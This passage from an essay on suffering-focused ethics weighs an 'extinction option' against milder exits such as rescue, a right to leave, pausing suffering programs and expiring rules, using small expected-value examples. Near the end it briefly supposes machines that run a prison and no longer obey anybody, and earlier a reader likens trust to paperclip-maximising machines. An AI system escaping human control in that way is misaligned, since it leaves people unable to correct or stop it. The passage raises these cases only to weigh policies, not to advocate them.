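*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* objects that the people in a terrible future will probably be unable or unwilling to end it. If they were thoughtful, kind and able to act together, their future would probably not be so terrible. Lukas Gloor, whom the post quotes, similarly argues that leaving the decision to wise and compassionate descendants addresses suffering only in the case where help is least needed.

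Suppose there is a 5% chance of a disappointing future worth −10, in which decent people remain in control, and a 1% chance of a hell worth −1,000, in which they do not. The expected loss is 0.5 from the disappointing future and 10 from the hell. If only decent people would choose extinction, keeping that option available removes less than 5% of the total expected loss.

The option value argument fails most clearly when those who suffer have no power, as with farm animals and digital workers, because the people who may be able to reflect for as long as they like are not the ones who suffer. One reader of the post adds that thoughtful humans might still favour harsh punishment, or value free will more than preventing harm. The reader compares trusting such people to trusting machines designed to fill the universe with paperclips because they have paused to debate what colour the paperclips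 should be.

Gloor still gives option value some weight, partly because our descendants may discover something that changes how we should think about these risks. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, who doubt that hastening extinction would reduce the risk of misery, note that risk-weighted expected utility can weaken the case for waiting to learn more. Under that theory, a sufficiently cautious person may even have reason to turn down free information.

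Keeping extinction available is an attempt to solve this problem by letting people who are free now choose for people who will not be. But the mechanism preserves their choice only if it works as they intended. If a false alarm triggered it, nobody would be left to correct the mistake.

### Less drastic exits

A mistaken rescue does much less harm than a mistaken extinction. Suppose again that there is a 1% chance of a hell worth −100 and a 99% chance of a good future worth 100. If a successful rescue turns the hell into a good future, it gains 200 units over doing nothing, so the expected benefit is 2. If a mistaken intervention loses 1 unit, the expected loss is at most 0.99. The policy would be worthwhile even if rescuers intervened unnecessarily in every good future, but they would need a way past the regime's defences.

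A right to leave would require less force. It could protect people who know that life is better elsewhere and are able to travel. It would also give rulers who wanted to keep their subjects a reason to treat them well. It would do little for animals, or for workers designed to want to stay. A digital mind might be able to leave by transmitting itself to another star, but its owner could keep a copy, so the right would have to include the deletion of any copies left behind.

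Stopping the process that causes the suffering would often be enough. A guardian that suspected a program was in pain could pause and store it, then restart it if the suspicion proved wrong. In the galaxy with the doubtful computers, the people would keep their good lives, apart from whatever they lost by doing without the machines. Unlike extinction, pausing also keeps later choices open. Animals can't be paused, but farmers could stop breeding them and care for the last generation.

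Rules that expire unless people renew them, as MacAskill proposes for important commitments, could end suffering that continues only because of an old law. They would not stop a ruler who wanted to renew that law. An expiry rule could also make the extinction option safer by having the option lapse unless many independent groups regularly agreed to keep it.

These milder exits should also attract more support, since few potential allies would welcome a device that could kill them. The Center for Reducing Suffering argues that even people who care only about reducing what is bad have strong practical reasons to cooperate with others, partly because people with many different values already want to prevent the worst outcomes.

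None of these exits would work on a planet where machines run the prison and no longer obey anybody. This is the strongest case for the back door, but the back door would have to survive there too. If its designers could protect it from the machines for a billion years, they could presumably give the same protection to a mechanism that switched the machines off and freed the prisoners. Extinction would be the better choice only if destroying the civilisation were much easier than freeing it. Stone may be right that there is no defence against some weapons, but then, for the back door to work, somebody would have to keep ready the kind of weapon that his governance system is supposed to stop anyone from using.
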